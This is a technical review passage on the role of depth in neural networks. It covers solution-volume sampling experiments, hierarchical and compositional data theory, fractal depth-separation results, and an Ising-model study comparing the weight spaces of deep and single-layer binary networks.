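The theorem about width is also consistent with the good results of infinitely wide networks on MNIST. Images of the same digit resemble each other, and a wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar images. In matrix reconstruction, each column of the matrix is the network's output for a separate input, and these inputs are all perpendicular. With a symmetric nonlinearity, the output for one input therefore gives no information about the output for another. How well sampling works depends on how similar the inputs are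 as well as on the shape of the network.

### Larger training sets

Peleg and Hein's experiments left open what happens with more data. In 2026 Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and estimated the volume of solutions with a method borrowed from molecular simulation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues found that, in many tasks, most of the low-loss volume held solutions about as good as those of carefully tuned SGD, or better. In one of their examples, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

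Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the disagreement, so they tested sizes in between. They used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so the volume of a region of weight space is the number of weight settings in it. With about 76,000 weights, there are too many settings to check one by one, and guess and check would almost never find one that fits 600 images in ten categories.

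Instead they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy. It sorts weight settings into bins by training and test accuracy, and estimates how many settings each bin holds:

1. The algorithm starts with the same estimate for every bin and takes a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time.
2. If a flip would move the walk from a bin with estimate $g$ to one with estimate $g'$, the algorithm accepts it with probability $g/g'$, or always if $g'$ is smaller.
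3. After every step, it multiplies the estimate of the current bin by a factor, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. Once the walk has visited all the bins about equally often, the algorithm moves the factor closer to 1 and repeats the process.

Suppose one bin holds 1,000 times as many settings as another. A walk that accepted every flip would spend 1,000 times as long in the larger bin. When the estimates of the bin sizes are right, the algorithm accepts only one in 1,000 moves from the small bin to the large one, so the walk spends equal time in both. Equal time therefore indicates that the estimates are in the right proportion. The longest run took 645 hours.

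Among the bins with no training errors, the one with the most settings gives the accuracy that random sampling would typically reach. The table compares this accuracy with that of full-batch gradient descent. The network with three hidden layers has one more convolutional layer than the network with two, adding only 324 weights. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small photographs of clothing.

| Data and number of training images | Sampled, two hidden layers | Sampled, three | Trained, two hidden layers | Trained, three |
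|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 58.7% | 55.2% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 78.8% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 61.5% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 65.6% | 76.4% | 71.0% |

The advantage of training generally shrank with more data. With two hidden layers on MNIST, it fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of good solutions matters more as the dataset grows.

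The trend is less clear than those two figures suggest. With three hidden layers on MNIST, the accuracy gap grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. With small-batch training instead, the gap grew between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of network and data set. Accuracy gaps also tend to shrink as both methods improve, so comparing errors helps. With two hidden layers on MNIST, sampled networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Extrapolating from 600 images to the millions that people use would be risky.

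The extra layer had little consistent effect on the accuracy of sampled networks, raising it in three rows of the table and lowering it in the other three, including both rows with 600 images. It lowered the accuracy of the trained networks in every row, by 3 to 5.4 points, although some results varied by several points between runs. Weights of −1 and 1 require a special training method, so these drops may partly reflect how well that method handles an extra layer.

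The image experiments therefore neither show that depth gives good solutions more volume nor rule it out. Their simple networks had at most four hidden layers, and they used only a few hundred training images, too few for even trained deep networks to have much advantage over shallow ones. Depth helps sampled networks most clearly in Alexander and colleagues' matrix experiments, where the true solution is one that deep matrix products already favour.

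### Volume or simplicity

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume isn't a separate explanation from the bias towards simple functions. Which solutions count as good depends on the test data, not just on the network and the training set. Saying that networks do well because good solutions have a large volume is therefore close to restating what we want to explain. The bias towards simple functions, by contrast, is a property of the network and its random weights, and it predicts good results when the true function is simple.

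Volume has a practical advantage because researchers can estimate it without choosing a measure of complexity. The exact measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's answers, cannot be computed in general. Comparing sampled networks with trained ones also tests whether training adds anything, which a theory of simple functions alone does not settle. Peleg and Hein's sampled networks did much better than chance, which a simplicity bias can explain, but the rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 95% came from gradient descent.

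Learning theory makes the link between volume and performance precise for yes-or-no tasks. If random weights compute the true function with probability $p$, guess and check needs at most $1/p$ attempts on average, however many weights the network has. It therefore behaves much like a method that chooses from a list of $1/p$ functions. The error of such a method is at most about $\ln(1/p)$ divided by the number of examples, plus a small term that depends on the confidence required. If $p$ is $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$, roughly 1,450 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. Guess and check would still need far too many attempts to be practical at this $p$.

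On this account, adding a layer improves sampled networks if it makes functions like the true one more likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected a network's size to have little effect on these probabilities once the network can express all the functions. Mingard and colleagues (2023) separate why large networks do well at all from why one design does better than another, and address only the first question, whereas the effect of depth falls mainly under the second.

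The estimates of $P(S)$ can still help compare designs. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in two categories, Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the error of 48.5% for a convolutional network with four hidden layers and 51.8% for a fully connected network with one. The trained networks had errors of 32.0% and 34.1%, so the limits ranked them correctly. But the networks differed in type as well as depth, so the difference can't be credited to depth.

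## From 2019: depth or the structure of the data?

A bias towards simple functions helps only when the true function is simple, and the benefit of depth may likewise depend on the task. A photograph of a face contains eyes and a mouth, an eye contains curves, and a curve consists of edges. Deep networks may do well on photographs because each layer can build one level of this hierarchy from the level below. If so, depth helps because it matches the structure of the data, and extra layers should not help on data without a hierarchy.

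The idea started as an answer to the curse of dimensionality. The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary continuous function grows exponentially with the number of directions in which the inputs vary. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, cite an estimate that ImageNet's photographs vary in about 50 effective dimensions. Learning an arbitrary function of that many dimensions would take more than $10^{20}$ examples, but ImageNet has about ten million. Networks can learn from it only because the task has a special structure.

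In 2016 Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Tomaso Poggio proposed that this structure is compositional, meaning that the function combines its inputs a few at a time, as in

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=h_3\big(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)\big).$$

A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-n/m}$ neurons to approximate an arbitrary function of $n$ inputs with $m$ derivatives to within $\varepsilon$. For a compositional function, a deep network with the same tree structure as the function needs only about $(n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$, because each node of the tree has just two inputs. With eight inputs, one derivative and an error of 0.1, that is 700 neurons instead of 100 million, ignoring constants. However, the larger number is for the hardest functions of eight inputs, so one hidden layer might need fewer neurons for a compositional function.

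In the same year, Elchanan Mossel studied hierarchical data, in which a label at the root of a tree generates the input level by level. He proved that a class of deep algorithms can recover the label efficiently where a class of shallow ones cannot. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that this left open how his algorithms relate to training a deep network by gradient descent.

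### Coarse and fine detail in fractals

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, used fractal data to connect the two questions. A fractal with $n$ levels is made by replacing a square with several smaller copies of itself, then doing the same to every copy, for $n$ rounds in total. Half of the examples are points inside the fractal and half are outside, and the network has to tell them apart.

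Deep networks can represent such fractals with few neurons by folding, as with the sawtooth. Each pair of hidden layers folds all the copies onto one another, so the next pair only has to handle one smaller fractal. For a fractal in the plane that makes four copies at each of 40 levels, this uses 80 hidden layers of 40 neurons each. If the examples leave no gaps, a network with one hidden layer needs at least about 770,000 neurons to classify them all correctly.

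The accuracy a shallower network can reach depends on where the outside points lie. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz describe this with an approximation curve $P(j)$, the accuracy of a classifier that treats the first $j$ levels as the whole fractal. With five levels and outside points spread evenly among them, the curve rises from 50% by ten percentage points per level, so two levels are enough for 70%. If all the outside points lie in the smallest gaps, the curve stays at 50% until the last level. The classes then differ only in fine detail, and shallow networks can hardly beat guessing.

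Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that deep networks fail on such data too. They used the Cantor set, which starts as the interval from 0 to 1 and loses the middle third of every remaining interval in each round. Suppose the set has 43 levels, all the outside points lie in the gaps removed last, and the network has four hidden layers of 100 neurons. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the gradient of the average loss at the random starting weights is exactly zero and the network classifies half the points correctly.

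The proof relies on the set being very small. After 42 rounds, its intervals have a total length of about 0.00000004, so it is very unlikely that any neuron switches on or off inside one of them. The network's output is then linear on each interval. Inside and outside points are equally common there and have the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. Training on a finite sample would still produce small random steps, but the loss is so flat around the starting point that these steps are very unlikely to improve the network much.

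The guarantee only applies to extremely fine detail. At 43 levels the intervals are about $3\times10^{-21}$ wide, far narrower than the gap of about $10^{-16}$ between standard 64-bit numbers near 1. But the experiments show the same problem with only five or six levels. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 points from four fractals in the plane. The table gives the test accuracy of networks 400 neurons wide. Its depths appear to count hidden layers, because width also affects the shallowest networks. The last row uses the finest of the six mixtures of detail that they tried, and the other rows use the coarsest.

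| Hidden layers | Sierpinski triangle | 2D Cantor set | Pentaflake | Vicsek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% | 76% | 68% |
| 2 | 95% | 87% | 83% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% | 86% | 82% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| 5, finest detail | 98% | 61% | 54% | 59% |

Deeper networks did better on all four fractals when the data was coarse, but on fine data the deepest networks fell towards chance on every fractal except the triangle. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that the triangle is an exception because it makes only three copies per round, which leaves few regions to separate. On a six-level version of the Vicsek fractal with only fine detail, networks of every depth stayed just above 50% accuracy.

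### Deeper is better only when shallow is good

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that this holds generally. If networks' error gets exponentially close to 50% as they become shallower, gradient-based training of a deep network should fail with high probability, even if some choice of weights solves the task perfectly. Their intuition is that when no shallow network can separate the classes, any division of the input space into a few regions leaves both classes equally common in each. A deep network with random weights only rearranges the regions, so its gradient nearly vanishes.

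Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved a version for gradient descent on inputs spread evenly over a cube. If networks with two hidden layers and limited width cannot approximate the target even slightly better than a constant function does, gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn it in a reasonable number of steps. The width limit is necessary because two hidden layers of unlimited width can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. The result implies that gradient descent cannot learn Telgarsky's sawtooth, the standard example of what depth can represent.

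The theorem requires shallow networks to be only slightly better than a constant answer. It therefore allows depth to help a lot, as long as that help starts from something a simpler network can find.

### Why deep kernels are no better than shallow ones

Depth also adds little if the hidden layers barely change during training, as happens in very wide networks with the usual scaling. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the output for a new input from that input's similarity to each training example. The architecture fixes the measure of similarity before training starts.

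For ReLU networks this measure hardly depends on depth. Take a fully connected network with $k$ hidden layers and two inputs of equal length at a small angle $\theta$, in radians. As a fraction of its maximum, their similarity is approximately

$$1-\frac{k\,\theta}{2\pi}.$$

For inputs one degree apart, the similarity is 0.997 with one hidden layer and 0.986 with five. It falls faster with more layers, but at every depth it falls in proportion to the angle. The shape of this fall determines how much data the method needs to learn fine detail, and the steepness only changes the constants.

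Alberto Bietti and Francis Bach proved this in 2021. With $d$ inputs, the kernel picks up patterns of frequency $j$ with a strength that shrinks like $j^{-d}$, however many hidden layers the network has. A deep fully connected kernel can therefore learn essentially the same functions as a shallow one, at the same rate. For these networks, any larger gain from depth must come from feature learning, in which the hidden layers adapt to the data.

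### Learning a function in stages

Feature learning helps when training can find a function one piece at a time. In 2021 Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues studied staircase functions of inputs that are 1 or −1, such as

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3.$$

The product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone is uncorrelated with any single input or pair of inputs, so early training gives no indication of which inputs matter. In the staircase, training can find $x_1$ from the first term, then $x_2$ from the second and $x_3$ from the third. Abbe and colleagues proved that deep networks trained layer by layer can learn such functions efficiently by combining simple features into more complex ones. A year later, they showed that when only a few inputs matter, a network with one hidden layer can also learn them from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, so the staircase makes these functions learnable without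 requiring a second hidden layer.

A second hidden layer helps more clearly when the target applies one function to the result of another. Networks with one hidden layer learn weighted sums of the inputs. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023) showed in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* that networks with two can learn a nonlinear feature, such as a quadratic function of all the inputs. With $d$ inputs and a quadratic feature, their method needed about $d^4$ examples. Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced this to $d^2$. If a polynomial of degree $q$ acts on a feature of degree $k$, their method needs about $d^k$ examples and a kernel method needs about $d^{kq}$. For a cubic function of a quadratic feature of 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 examples compared with $10^{12}$.

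These comparisons are with kernel methods, which a network with one hidden layer could outperform by learning features. In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) compared directly with networks with one hidden layer, using a function that equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. They proved that gradient descent can learn the function with two layers of nonlinear neurons, while for some input distributions no network with one hidden layer of reasonable size can approximate it well. This is consistent with the conjecture of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, which rules out learning only those targets on which shallow networks barely beat guessing.

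Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, calculated how many examples each kind of model needs to learn the same target. In their main example, the $d$ inputs are independent normal random numbers. The target takes $\sqrt d$ weighted sums of the inputs, applies a cubic polynomial to each, adds the results to get $h$, and outputs $\tanh(h)$. The table shows what each model learns as the number of examples grows, with the counts for $d = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants.

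| Model | About $d^{1.5}$ (32,000) | About $d^2$ (1 million) | About $d^3$ (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | Nothing | Quadratic approximation | Cubic approximation |
| One hidden layer | Cubic approximation | No further gain | Terms of degree six |
| Two hidden layers | Whole target | | |

The $\sqrt d$ weighted sums have $d^{1.5}$ weights in total, so a network needs about that many examples to find them. A network with one hidden layer then has to fit a function of $\sqrt d$ variables instead of $d$, but it fits it as a polynomial, one degree at a time. A second hidden layer can learn $h$ itself from another $d^{1.5}$ examples, which leaves only a function of one variable to fit.

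Dandi and colleagues proved the result for two hidden layers trained one at a time by a special procedure. The limits for one hidden layer come from a less formal argument that counts the unknowns. In simulations, ordinary training of all layers together did about as well as the layer-by-layer procedure, and both beat the best error that one hidden layer should be able to reach. The theorem also assumes that the target contains simple components that early training can detect. This excludes targets such as the sign of a product of three hidden quantities, which lacks such components for the same reason as $x_1x_2x_3$.

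### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues went beyond two levels with a model whose hierarchy can have any depth. Each class label has $m$ alternative spellings, each a sequence of $s$ high-level symbols. Each of these symbols has $m$ spellings in lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. The spelling rules are random, but no sequence spells two different symbols. The network receives only the $s^L$ symbols at the lowest level and has to name the class.

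With 10 classes, 10 spellings per symbol, pairs of symbols and three levels, an input has 8 symbols and there are 100 million possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer learned the task only when the training set contained a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks needed about

$$\text{number of classes}\times m^L$$

examples, or 10,000 in this case. With a fourth level, the number of possible inputs rises to $10^{16}$ but the deep networks' requirement only to 100,000. The measurements for shallow networks used two levels and inputs of four symbols, so the exponential cost for longer inputs is an extrapolation.

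The deep networks learned which sequences were synonyms, meaning that they stood for the same symbol. Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the hidden layers' outputs changed. From the second layer on, the outputs became insensitive to the swaps at about the training set size where the test error dropped. Replacing each sequence with the symbol it stands for shortens the input by a factor of $s$, and repeating this at each level gives the label.

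Ren and colleagues proved that a deep convolutional network can do this efficiently. Their network has one layer per level, groups the symbols as the hierarchy does, and learns one layer at a time from the bottom up. Each layer learns to predict the label from only the first group of symbols at its level. Synonyms give the same prediction, so the output passed to the next layer identifies the symbol that the group stands for.

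The predictions for two groups that are not synonyms differ by only about $m^{-L/2}$ at the lowest level. The random error in an average over $N$ examples is about $1/\sqrt N$, so detecting the difference takes about $m^L$ examples. This agrees with the measurements of Cagnetta and colleagues, apart from factors that grow more slowly. Nobody has yet proved that shallow networks need exponentially many examples here, so this half of the separation between deep and shallow networks rests on experiments and approximate arguments.

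Networks can learn much deeper hierarchies if the training data also include labels for the simpler questions. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, studied tasks with many yes-or-no labels, such as whether an image contains a dark region, a leaf or a car. The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, and each later one is an easy function of simpler ones. He proved that residual networks trained layer by layer learn all the labels from a reasonable number of examples, even if the data don't indicate which labels are simple. Some of these hierarchies require networks whose depth grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

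The top label alone could be impossible to learn, since it might depend on a cryptographic function. Daniely suggests that large language models succeed partly because the internet supplied simpler labels on a huge scale. But his theorem requires every training example to have all its correct labels, and he notes that real examples usually come with only one.

### Hierarchies that gradient descent cannot learn

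A hierarchical target function doesn't guarantee that depth will help. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, studied functions that combine independent inputs in a tree, where each input feeds into only one branch. They proved that if every step of the tree is sufficiently nonlinear, the output becomes extremely sensitive to noise as the number of levels grows.

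One example is a repeated majority vote. It starts with $3^L$ random votes of 1 or −1, replaces each group of three by its majority, and repeats this for $L$ rounds, until one vote is left. If 5% of the original votes are flipped at random, the correlation between the old and new results is 0.86 after one round, 0.55 after five, and 0.17 after ten. With ten rounds, which take 59,049 votes, the final result stays the same only about 58% of the time.

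Simple functions of the inputs are stable under noise, so they barely correlate with such a target, and early training has little to build on. Li and Mossel showed that, for one kind of noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks, the effort needed to beat guessing grows exponentially with the number of levels. If the number of levels is the logarithm of the number of inputs, as in the majority example, the effort is still polynomial in the number of inputs. But if each step's output is uncorrelated with each of its inputs, as when each step multiplies two votes, the effort is exponential in the number of inputs.

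Li and Mossel don't see a conflict with the positive results of Dandi and colleagues and of Ren and colleagues, because those concern hierarchies in which some signal about the label survives down to the input. The spelling rules of the random hierarchy model also make neighbouring symbols depend on one another, whereas Li and Mossel's inputs are independent. Depth can therefore exploit a hierarchy only if its lower levels carry some information about the answer.

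### Experiments that could separate the causes

To find out whether depth or the data's structure causes a gain, we can remove the structure and see whether the gain remains. The most drastic way is to give the training images random labels. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and found that fully connected networks with one hidden layer and with three both fitted almost all the training images. Random labels leave nothing to learn about new images, so such an experiment can only test whether depth helps a network fit its training data. Here it could not show much of a difference, because both networks were already close to a perfect fit.

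A milder intervention is to scramble the pixels of every image in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the neighbourhoods that convolutional layers use. If extra convolutional layers stopped helping on scrambled images, most of their benefit would have to come from how well they suit the layout of photographs.

Urban and colleagues come close to this test, because a fully connected network treats all pixels alike at the start of training, so scrambling them would not affect how well it learns. On CIFAR-10, extra layers kept improving their convolutional networks, but fully connected networks of the same size did worse with five hidden layers than with two. This suggests that depth helps much more when the layers suit the structure of images. The comparison is not exact, though, because convolutional networks also share weights across the image, and scrambling would not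 change that.

Synthetic data allow cleaner comparisons because the experimenter knows the hierarchy. Three designs bear on the question:

- **Same hierarchy, different signal.** The fractal experiments changed only where the outside points lay. Depth helped on the coarse Vicsek data but made no visible difference on the fine six-level version.
- **Same data and architecture, no feature learning.** Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks on the random hierarchy model in the regime where hidden layers barely change. The networks needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the hierarchy.
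- **Different depths on a known hierarchy.** Networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels followed the $m^L$ law, and this was true of fully connected networks as well as convolutional ones. The wiring therefore doesn't have to match the tree in advance.

When a target has no intermediate levels and depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, one hidden layer that learns features is enough to avoid the curse of dimensionality, as Cagnetta and colleagues note. Such targets can't reveal an advantage of depth, so Dandi and colleagues chose hierarchical ones.

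On real photographs nobody knows the hierarchy, so the evidence is less direct. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained convolutional networks of several depths on CIFAR-10. Accuracy improved gradually with depth, and the shallowest networks already did well, as on the coarse fractals. They also cite an ImageNet experiment in which the right category was among the top five guesses 25% of the time for a network with one hidden layer and 60% for a three-layer network, against 0.5% for random guessing. Both results fit their conjecture, but any task on which extra layers help gradually would give similar results, whether or not the data have a hierarchy.

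## 2020 to 2021: deep and single-layer weight spaces compared directly

A direct way to study how depth changes weight space is to collect many weight settings that solve the same task and compare them across networks of different depths. Zou and Huang (2021) did this in *Data-driven effective model shows a liquid-like deep learning* for a network with two hidden layers and one with none. They reported that the good weights of the deep network form a single connected region, while those of the single-layer network fall into separate clusters. If so, added layers change the shape of the solution set in a way that should make training easier. Their method builds on work that physicists began in the 1980s on much simpler networks.

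### Gardner's volume

In 1987 and 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner asked how much of a network's weight space remains once the network has to get a given set of examples right. She studied the perceptron, a single-layer network with one output, which answers 1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. With $M$ examples, inputs $\xi^\mu$ and correct answers $y^\mu$, the Gardner volume is the share of weight settings $w$ for which

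$$y^\mu\,(w\cdot\xi^\mu)>0\quad\text{for every }\mu=1,\dots,M.$$

This is the volume of the solution set when a solution must make zero training errors. Each example cuts away part of weight space, so the volume depends mainly on $\alpha=M/N$, the number of examples per weight. For random examples and many weights, solutions almost never exist above a critical $\alpha$, called the capacity. The capacity is 2 for real-valued weights.

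If every weight has to be +1 or −1, measuring the volume means counting solutions. $N$ weights have $2^N$ settings, and each random example rules out half of them on average, so $M$ examples leave an average of $2^{N-M}$ solutions. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated that the capacity is about 0.833 examples per weight, lower than the one example per weight that this average suggests. With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, the average number of solutions is still $2^{100}$, but almost all sets of examples have none, and a few exceptional sets with huge numbers of solutions produce the average.

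### Isolated solutions and dense clusters

Below the capacity, a binary perceptron has a huge number of solutions, but almost all of them are isolated. Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, calculated how many other solutions differ from a randomly chosen one in a given share $d$ of the weights. They found none below a minimum distance, which is a fixed share of the weights for each $\alpha$ and grows with $\alpha$.

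A rough estimate shows why. With 10,000 weights and 4,000 random examples, flipping one weight changes every weighted sum by 2, which gives the wrong answer on about 30 examples whose sums were close to zero. Correcting those 30 requires flipping other weights, which causes errors on more examples, and so on until a large share of the weights has changed.

A search that flips a few weights at a time should therefore get stuck, but several simple algorithms find solutions at up to about 0.69 to 0.75 examples per weight. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) showed in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* that these algorithms find unusual solutions. They repeated the physicists' calculation but counted solutions with more neighbours more heavily. This revealed dense clusters with cores where nearly every weight setting is a solution. The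 clusters contain such a small share of all solutions that sampling solutions at random would almost never find them.

Simulations confirmed this. Baldassi and colleagues started from a solution that one of the algorithms had found and flipped weights one at a time. They got far from the starting point while staying among solutions. When a hidden perceptron supplied the correct answers, the algorithms' solutions also did better on new examples than typical solutions did. Here, as in Peleg and Hein's experiments, training found better solutions than random sampling would.

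Baldassi and colleagues also trained a multilayer network with about ten million binary weights on MNIST. It made no training errors and had a test error of 1.25%. Its solution belonged to a large connected cluster, as did the solutions that training found for networks without hidden layers.

Mathematicians have since confirmed much of this picture. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) reports a proof that typical solutions are isolated in the symmetric binary perceptron, a variant in which each weighted sum must stay within a band around zero. *Binary perceptron* (2021) proves that when there are few examples per weight, an efficient algorithm can find solutions in a rare, well-connected cluster. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) gives evidence that learning becomes hard for algorithms when the cluster that extends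 to large distances disappears.

The solution set of a binary network can therefore look connected or disconnected depending on which solutions we examine, because typical solutions can be isolated even though the ones training finds are not.

### Two million trained networks

Zou and Huang also used binary weights, so they could treat a network's weights like the atoms of a magnet, each of which points up or down. To keep the number of weights small, they reduced each MNIST image to 20 numbers, its top principal components, which capture about 64.5% of the variation among the images. The deep network had 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 15 neurons each and 10 outputs. This gave it $300+225+150=675$ weights, with about $10^{203}$ possible settings.

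Gradient descent can't make small changes to a weight that is either +1 or −1, so Zou and Huang gave each weight a probability of being +1 and trained the probabilities. After each training run, they drew ten weight settings from the trained probabilities and kept the one with the highest test accuracy if it reached the required threshold. They repeated this until they had two million settings, each with a test accuracy between 80% and 83%.

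They then fitted a probability distribution to the collection:

$$P(w)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}w_iw_j+\sum_i h_iw_i\Big).$$

This is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. A positive $h_i$ makes weight $i$ more likely to be +1, and a positive $J_{ij}$ makes weights $i$ and $j$ more likely to agree. Zou and Huang adjusted the 675 values of $h$ and 227,475 values of $J$ until the model reproduced the average of every weight and the correlation of every pair. The Ising model has the highest entropy of all distributions that match these averages and correlations, so it adds no other assumptions.

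To explore the shape of this distribution, they picked a reference setting $w^*$ from the collection and added a term $x\sum_i w^*_iw_i$ to the exponent. A positive $x$ pulls the weights towards the reference, and a negative $x$ pushes them away. For each $x$ they calculated the average distance $d$, meaning the share of weights that differ from the reference, and the entropy $s(d)$. The model then contains about $e^{Ns(d)}$ settings at that distance. The entropy can never exceed

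$$-d\ln d-(1-d)\ln(1-d),$$

which counts all the settings at distance $d$, good or bad.

If the distribution is one connected region, the distance should change smoothly with $x$. If it consists of separate clusters, the distance should jump when the weights move from one cluster to another. The jump should also happen at a different $x$ when $x$ is changed back, an effect called hysteresis. Iron does the same in a magnetic field, keeping its magnetisation after the field reverses until the reversed field is strong enough to flip it.

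Zou and Huang did this in three cases:

| | Deep, all images | Deep, few images | Single-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 20-15-15-10 | 20-15-15-10 | 20-10 |
| Weights | 675 | 675 | 200 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 500 | 60,000 |
| Test accuracy required | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Settings collected | 2 million | 1 million | 0.5 million |
| Distance as $x$ changes | Smooth | Smooth | Jumps, with hysteresis |

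The single-layer network's entropy curve had gaps, meaning that the model contained no weight settings at some distances from the reference. There were two jumps around some references. The deep network had neither jumps nor gaps. Zou and Huang concluded that adding hidden layers replaces a broken weight space with a smooth, connected one, and that this is a benefit of depth.

### What else differed

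The jump can't come from the lack of hidden layers alone. With real-valued weights, the usual classification loss of a single-layer network is convex, so if two settings have a low loss, every point on the straight line between them does too. The low-loss set is therefore connected even without hidden layers. At most, Zou and Huang's result shows that hidden layers offset a problem caused by restricting weights to +1 and −1. Trained deep networks with real-valued weights also have low-loss paths between them, but this gives them no advantage over single-layer networks.

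The single-layer network was also much smaller, with 300 training images per weight compared with 89 for the deep network. In the binary perceptron, adding examples per weight moves solutions further apart. With 67 input components instead of 20, the single-layer network would have had 670 weights, about as many as the deep network. A network with one hidden layer of 22 neurons would have had 660. Zou and Huang reported entropy curves for neither. They call their single-layer network "shallow", but they did not test a network with one hidden layer, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether adding a second matters.

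The different accuracy thresholds matter less than they seem to. The deep network trained on all the images had to reach 80% and the single-layer network only 70%, but the deep network trained on 500 images also had to reach only 70%, and its curve was smooth. Still, the single-layer network is less accurate than a deep one with hidden layers of this size, so 70% may be closer to its maximum accuracy. Fewer solutions meet a threshold near a network's maximum, and they may be further apart.

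Finally, all the settings came from training. As the binary perceptron shows, trained solutions can be quite different from typical ones, so the collections show where training ends up but not necessarily what the whole solution set looks like. This would matter less if the goal were only to explain why training succeeds. But Baldassi and colleagues found trained single-layer networks in connected clusters too, so it is harder to attribute the break to missing hidden layers.

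### What a model of pairs misses

The Ising model matches only the averages of single weights and the correlations between pairs, which becomes a more serious limitation as networks get deeper. One example is the chain of weights that must multiply to 1, with each weight either +1 or −1. With two weights, the solutions are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The weights always agree, so their correlation is 1, and the Ising model correctly gives two separate points.

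With three weights, there are four solutions, one with all three weights at +1 and three with exactly one weight at +1. Any two solutions differ in two weights, so all four are isolated. Each weight is +1 in half of the solutions, and each pair of weights agrees in half of them, so every average and every pair correlation is zero. The best-fitting Ising model therefore gives all eight settings the same probability. It represents the four isolated solutions as one smooth region, and half of the settings in that region don't solve the task.

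Zou and Huang's deep network has three layers of weights, so every path from an input to an output multiplies three weights. In their single-layer network, each output is a sum of terms with one weight each. The model is therefore more likely to miss constraints in the deep network, and missing a constraint makes the weight space look smoother.

Zou and Huang started the Ising model at a good setting of the weights and let it flip weights at random according to its probabilities. The deep network's test accuracy drifted down to chance level, while the single-layer network's weights stayed trapped near the starting point. This suggests that the smooth region around the deep network's solutions consists largely of settings that don't solve the task. Zou and Huang acknowledge that the model captures only pairwise relationships between weights, and recommend drawing good settings from the trained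 probabilities instead. They interpret the drift as a sign that there are no high barriers. But if the model assigns high probability to bad settings, its lack of barriers is weak evidence about whether barriers separate the good ones.

For triples drawn from 200 randomly chosen weights, about 82% of the model's predicted three-weight correlations were within 0.015 of the measured values. But only 45,000 of the network's roughly 51 million triples, fewer than one in a thousand, lie along a single path from input to output. A model could therefore pass this test and still miss every constraint like the one in the three-weight example.

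Other checks gave similar results. An Ising model fitted by a different method, with 73.5% of its couplings set to zero, was also smooth for the deep network. References with low, medium and high energy in the model gave similar curves. When Zou and Huang searched for the model's stable states from 2,000 random starting points, the results formed one peak for the deep network and two for the single-layer one. These checks make it unlikely that the fitting procedure caused the difference, but they all use pairwise models, so they can't detect anything that such models miss.

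### The loose middle layer

Zou and Huang also applied the method separately to the three groups of weights in the deep network. The 225 weights between the two hidden layers were the least constrained. With all the training images, their entropy nearly reached the upper limit, as if they were almost random. The 300 weights on the input side were the most constrained. With 500 images, the middle weights were still the least constrained, though their entropy was further from the limit. Zou and Huang compare the middle weights to a liquid, whose molecules can move freely, and suggest that they make learning fast.

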